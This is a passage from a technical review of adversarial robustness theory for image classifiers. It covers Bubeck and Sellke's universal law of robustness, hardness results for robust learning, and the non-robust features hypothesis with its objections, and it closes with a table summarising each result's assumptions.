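Robustness may also require larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

√(nd / p)

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise and the quality of the fit. A model with about n parameters can fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant will be around √d. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about n·d parameters.

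The proof counts functions:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions its output is nearly the same on almost all inputs, so it can hardly be 1 on half of them and −1 on the other half.
2. The probability that it fits n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

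Storing every training image and placing a smooth bump around each takes n(d + 1) parameters, so the bound is nearly the best possible. Training a large model and then compressing it into a small one is not a practical way to avoid the bound.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n·d is about 1.5 × 10⁸. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network had 316 million parameters, about twice n·d. Counting 50 million synthetic images would raise n·d to about 1.5 × 10¹¹, but the theorem applies only if the network fits all of them with an error below the noise level.

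The number of pixels probably overstates d, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that the effective dimension is slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If it were also 40 for CIFAR-10, n·d would be only 2 million.

In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. Assuming MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. For ImageNet they predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had at most a billion. LipNeXt, with 2 billion, is still below that range.

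The conclusion is weaker for the usual perturbation budgets because Bubeck and Sellke's examples scale distances so that the whole space of images has a diameter of about 1. On that scale, a function that falls from 1 to 0 over an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 between CIFAR-10 images has a Lipschitz constant of about 111. The formula then gives nd/111², or about 12,500 parameters, apart from the omitted factors. The full n·d requirement applies to functions that stay smooth over distances comparable to those between unrelated images.

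The law also assumes that the labels are noisy, the weights are not astronomically large, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property used in step 1. The bound does not apply if training stops once the fit reaches the noise level. The law concerns the fit to the training set, so a large enough network may still fail on new images.

Recent work extends the law without testing it on photographs. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers more general input distributions, models with several outputs, and data points that depend on one another. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) objects that a classifier's final answer jumps at the decision boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. It instead uses a stability measure based on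 distance to that boundary, and argues that stable classifiers also need more parameters than ordinary fitting does.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Bubeck and colleagues' main result supports the third explanation on their list. They construct a task that a simple linear classifier learns quickly but not robustly. A moderate number of examples contains enough information to find a classifier that withstands large perturbations, but a broad class of algorithms needs exponentially many steps to find one that withstands even small perturbations.

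This class consists of statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data, such as an average gradient. It includes the standard way of training neural networks. In the construction, the robust difference between the two classes of data lies in a few randomly chosen directions. Even in those directions, many of each class's averages match those of Gaussian noise, so an algorithm that doesn't know the directions learns almost nothing from each query.

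This hardness differs from the NP-completeness of verification, which concerns checking an existing network. It also depends on data designed to be difficult. No comparable result is known for photographs, and the steady progress of adversarial training since 2017 suggests that at least part of their robust structure is learnable.

Computational hardness could also help a defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classifier for which adversarial examples exist but attackers with limited computing power rarely find them, much as encryption relies on problems that are hard to solve. Such a classifier would have low robust accuracy by the definition used for image benchmarks but still be safe in practice.

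### Useful features that people cannot see

These theorems do not explain why ordinary training produces such fragile networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the fragility comes from non-robust features, which are patterns in images that really predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training rewards anything that predicts the label, so a network learns these features along with robust ones such as ears and tails.

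Their main experiment trained networks on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose another class, such as "dog".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network answer "dog".
3. Label the image "dog", although a person still sees a cat.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
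|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. When every cat is relabelled "dog", a network that learned from the visible content would classify real cats as dogs and score close to zero. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy in the last row is higher than both, so the network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real dogs.

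In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave substantial robustness. The hypothesis also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features.

Several objections narrow the claim. Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples do not come from useful features, by constructing ones that do not transfer between networks and cannot teach a new network to classify real images. Gabriel Goh showed that a little of the accuracy in the random-class experiment can come from robust features that leak into the perturbations. He also pointed out that a useful non-robust feature, as the paper defines it, could combine a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one.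 Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples have other causes too, but reply that such mixtures would not have let their networks generalise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

Non-robust features force a robust model to give up accuracy only when they carry information that no robust feature provides, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier instead, while adversarial training finds the robust one.

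| Result | Assumption | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Robust evidence is sometimes wrong, and only fragile evidence can correct it | Very high clean accuracy together with high robust accuracy | Data with reliable robust evidence |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Two Gaussian classes and an ℓ∞ attacker | Robust learning from as few examples as ordinary learning | Robustness with more data, or on data such as MNIST |
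| Gilmer and colleagues | Inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere | A noticeable error rate with all errors far from most inputs | A classifier with no errors |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes spread widely over all possible images | Labels that stay the same under small ℓ2 changes | Concentrated classes and most ℓ∞ budgets |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Noisy labels, isoperimetry and weights of limited size | Smooth fitting below the noise level with few parameters | Larger models, earlier stopping and small budgets |
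| Bubeck and colleagues | Specially constructed data and algorithms that learn from averages | Fast robust learning | Photographs and other kinds of algorithm |
| Yang and colleagues | Classes at least twice the budget apart | Nothing, since an accurate and robust classifier exists | Whether training can find that classifier |
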